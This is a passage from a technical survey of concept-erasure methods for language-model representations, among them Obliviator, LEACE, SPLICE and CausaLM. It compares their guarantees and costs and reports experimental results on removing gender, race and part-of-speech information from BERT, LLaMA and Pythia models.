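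Akbari and colleagues tested the erased vectors with several non-linear attackers and reported the accuracy of the best one. For BERT encoders fine-tuned on the task, the best earlier method left that accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing the majority class on three datasets. Obliviator brought it close to the majority guess on all three. The earlier methods included Adversarial Scrubbing, which trains an encoder against an adversary much as CausaLM does.

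The loss of accuracy depended on the data and the encoder. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and with profession labels available during erasure, removing gender from the biographies only mildly reduced accuracy on professions. In tweets where race and sentiment were made to correlate, the loss grew with the correlation. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because with an 80/20 split, Zhao and Gordon's theorem limits accuracy after complete erasure to 70% on data with the same skew.

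Obliviator would be a strong test of how much leakage contributes to CausaLM's errors, but nobody has shown that it gives better effect estimates. Using its vectors requires training a new classifier, so substituting that classifier for the original and retraining noise could again affect the estimates. Its option to preserve task labels could be used to preserve control concepts instead, though the experiments did not test this.

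No method is likely to guarantee protection against every attacker without destroying other information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, an encoder could store the concept in encrypted form, and no practical test would find it.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Control concepts | Access needed | Training cost | Original classifier kept? |
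|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausaLM | None | Named controls, one head each | Encoder weights and training data | Five passes through the texts, all layers | No |
| INLP | Linear, if the rounds continue long enough | None built in | Vectors | Up to dozens of linear classifiers | Possible, but usually refitted |
| LEACE | Exact for linear classifiers on the fitting data | None | Vectors | Covariances only, no gradient training | Yes |
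| SPLICE | Same as LEACE | Covariance with a chosen label | Vectors | Covariances only | Yes |
| LEOPARD | None exact; aims at equal distributions | None | Vectors | Gradient training of one projection | Possible |
| Obliviator | None exact; aims at independence | Can preserve chosen labels | Vectors | Several rounds of network training | No |

All six methods need labels for the treated concept. Those that edit vectors also need a way to pass the edited vectors to the classifier, so they can't be used with models available only through a text interface.

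### Large decoder models

Decoder models such as GPT and Llama generate text one token at a time. Abraham et al. ran CausaLM on GPT-2, a small, early decoder. Using it on a much larger decoder would mean retraining a copy of that model for every concept. Belrose et al. and Holstege et al. use linear edits instead in their experiments on larger decoders.

Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia models. They fitted the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes the next layer's input. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text.

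| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

SAL also meets the linear condition but does not minimise the change to the vectors. For a two-valued concept, it is the same as mean projection. On LLaMA 7B, SAL makes parts of speech look about two and a half times as important as LEACE does. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. But nobody knows the true effect, so LEACE may overestimate it too.

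Holstege and colleagues edited only the last layer of three Llama models to remove stereotypes about professions, such as that plumbers are men, while keeping facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. The numbers below are the factors by which the odds of "he" over "she" rise with each one-point increase in a profession's stereotype or factual score. A factor of 1 means no influence.

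| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

An edit used to estimate an effect should change only the stereotype, so a stronger reliance on facts is an error here, even though it may be welcome for reducing bias. By that standard, LEACE did better on Llama 2 7B and SPLICE did better on Llama 3 8B.
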